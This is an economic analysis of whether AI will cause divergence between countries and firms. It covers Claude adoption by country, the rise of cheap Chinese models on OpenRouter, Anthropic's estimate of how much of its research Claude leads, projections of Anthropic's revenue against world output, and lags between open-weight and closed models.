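The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a January 2026 paper by the president's economists, asks whether AI could separate countries as the Industrial Revolution did. It finds clear leaders in investment, performance and adoption, and notes that many of the measures double every few months. The economists have an interest in the answer, because they work for the president and the paper ends by reviewing what he is doing to keep America ahead. One of his policies, establishing "global dominance through technology exports", is nearly the opposite of the strategy Davidson describes, because every export spreads the technology.

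In September 2025, Anthropic published figures comparing each country's use of Claude with its working-age population. A score of 1 means a country uses Claude in proportion to that population.

| Country | Use of Claude relative to population |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.6 |
| Canada | 2.9 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

AI use rises strongly with income. People in more than 150 countries were already using Claude, so AI arrived almost everywhere at once, but per working-age person, Canada used it about 11 times as much as India, and Singapore 23 times as much as Nigeria. Comin and Mestieri found the same pattern of short delays and large gaps in use for recent technologies. The gaps in Claude use look larger than the fourfold gap they found for inventions of the 1980s, but the comparison is rough because they allowed for differences in income and their technologies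 had been spreading for decades. The figures also cover only Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China, and people in poorer countries may prefer a cheaper product.

On a standard set of tasks, Claude Fable costs an average of $2.75 per task, Kimi K3 $0.95 and DeepSeek's most capable model $0.04, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. An employer who pays a worker a dollar for a task would lose money by giving it to Fable but not to DeepSeek's model. Low prices could therefore shorten the delay in adopting AI that low wages would otherwise cause.

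Many developers have already switched to Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, Chinese models' share of use by companies rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in the first week of July 2026, @IT reports. Hindustan Times reports that American and Chinese models were used about equally in May, and that in June use of American models grew by two-thirds while use of Chinese models tripled, which works out to a Chinese share of about 64 percent.

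OpenRouter attracts people who shop around, so its data probably overstate the Chinese share of all AI use. They also measure text processed rather than money spent. Closed models earned 96 percent of what developers paid for models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. That was before the surge in Chinese use, but a company that gives its weights away will always find it hard to charge much, because any cloud provider can undercut it. When an American company runs a Chinese model on its own servers, China gains influence but hardly any income.

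### How much of AI research AI does

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the estimate on internal records, such as Slack messages, and placed each kind of work on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI. At the lowest level, AL0, people work without AI. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which is what Anthropic means by "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI works without human involvement. Anthropic put more than 90 percent of the work at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

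The rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months may exaggerate how much changed. If a great deal of work was already near the top of AL3, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved much of it above AL3 at once. Anthropic also used its own models to do the rating, and other companies haven't published comparable figures.

If Claude instantly did the 26 percent of the work that it leads, and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the remaining work raises this somewhat. For research to go ten times as fast, Claude would have to do 90 percent of the work instantly. The work people still do limits the overall speed, as in Jones and Tonetti's account of weak links, but here within a single company. Anthropic's own judgement is consistent with this arithmetic. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's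 August risk report called its research significantly faster because of AI, but that Anthropic did not think it was going twice as fast. Sytsma assumed that full automation would make research four times as fast.

Labour is less of a constraint than it was. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment in August. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), or about one for every six agents.

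Even much faster research would not necessarily put Anthropic further ahead. It sells its models to the public, so programmers at rival companies can use many of the same tools. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI is also trying to automate its own research. Anthropic would pull further ahead only to the extent that its internal models were better than those its rivals could buy or build.

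### One company's revenue against the world economy

Under the share formula, growth as fast as Anthropic's would quickly lead to dominance on paper. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, a 12.3-fold increase. World output is about $126 trillion a year, or $31.5 trillion a quarter. If revenue were the same as output, Anthropic would have 0.054 percent of the world economy, a ratio to the rest of the world's output (its odds) of about 1 to 1,850. To reach half, its odds would have to rise about 1,850-fold, to 1 to 1.

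A 12.3-fold rise in a year is a continuous growth rate of 2.51, and the rest of the world grows at about 0.03. Hence:

t = ln(1,850) ÷ (2.51 − 0.03) = 7.52 ÷ 2.48 ≈ 3 years

Revenue grew by 47 percent in the latest quarter, a continuous rate of 1.54 a year. At that pace, it would reach half of world output in about five years.

This is not a forecast, partly because a firm's revenue is larger than the value it adds. Anthropic had about $7 billion left in the quarter after paying for computing, so the value it added was at most roughly 40 percent of its revenue. Correcting for this changes little, because a firm growing this fast makes up the difference in four to seven months.

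The source of the money matters more. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much with it as a year earlier. If a customer now spends 2 percent of its budget on Claude, another ninefold increase would bring that to 18 percent, and a third would exceed the whole budget unless the budget grew. To keep growing at that rate, Anthropic would have to replace its customers' other suppliers or make the goods itself.

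Anthropic's revenue growth is also slowing. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) puts growth in the second quarter at 144 percent, three times the latest figure. The continuously compounded rate fell by more than half in three months. If it kept falling by the same proportion every quarter, revenue would level off at about $23 billion a quarter, or 0.07 percent of world output. If it halved only once a year, revenue would level off at about $130 billion a quarter, or 0.4 percent. Two quarters are far too few to tell which projection is closer, but both are far below half of world output.

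Chips are another limit. If its revenue grew 47 percent a quarter, Anthropic would take in almost $200 billion over the next year. If it still spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, it would need about $115 billion worth, but its commitments for the next twelve months come to $70 billion. It could buy more at short notice, as it did this year at high prices. It could also earn more from each chip, which is quite possible given that a year ago it spent about $1.50 on computing per dollar of revenue. Neither would be enough if its revenue reached half of world output, because at 58 cents per dollar it would have to spend about $37 trillion a year on computing.

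Finally, the formula treats the rest of the world as one slow-growing economy, but that world includes Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI's annual revenue, extrapolated from recent sales, tripled to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI’s most important number*. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion for Anthropic and $6.7 billion for OpenAI. If both companies grew at the same rate from there, their combined share of world output would be 79 percent by the time Anthropic's reached half.

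### Which gaps are closing

The measurements of 2025 and 2026 divide in much the same way as the gaps in Sytsma's model.

| | Points to convergence | Points to divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Open-weight models match public closed ones within months, and the top American companies are nearly level | Lags are longer on private tests, and the leaders have better models that they haven't released |
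| Hardware | Followers reach a known level with a fraction of the computing | Export controls, weaker Chinese chips and the leaders' huge orders |
| Deployment | Cheap Chinese models are spreading quickly among developers | Use rises with income, and the best open-weight models need dozens of chips |
| Research feedback | Rivals can buy or build similar tools | Claude's share of Anthropic's research work is rising fast |
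| Revenue | Growth is slowing and the leading company has changed | Anthropic's sales grew 12-fold in a year |

Most of the evidence for convergence concerns technology, and it is weaker if progress speeds up, because the same lag in time then means a larger gap in capability, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can finish doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can finish tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can. If the doubling time fell to two months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be 4.6.

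Mozilla's figures suggest that the followers are gaining. Mozilla puts the doubling time for open-weight models at 3.9 months, and if both trends continued, these models would catch up in about 11 months. However, the lag measured by Epoch AI grew from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026. Both changes are small compared with the difference between public and private tests, so it is too early to say whether the gap in technology is widening or narrowing. The gap in chips is more clearly widening, because Chinese companies have lost access to rented chips while American companies are ordering more.
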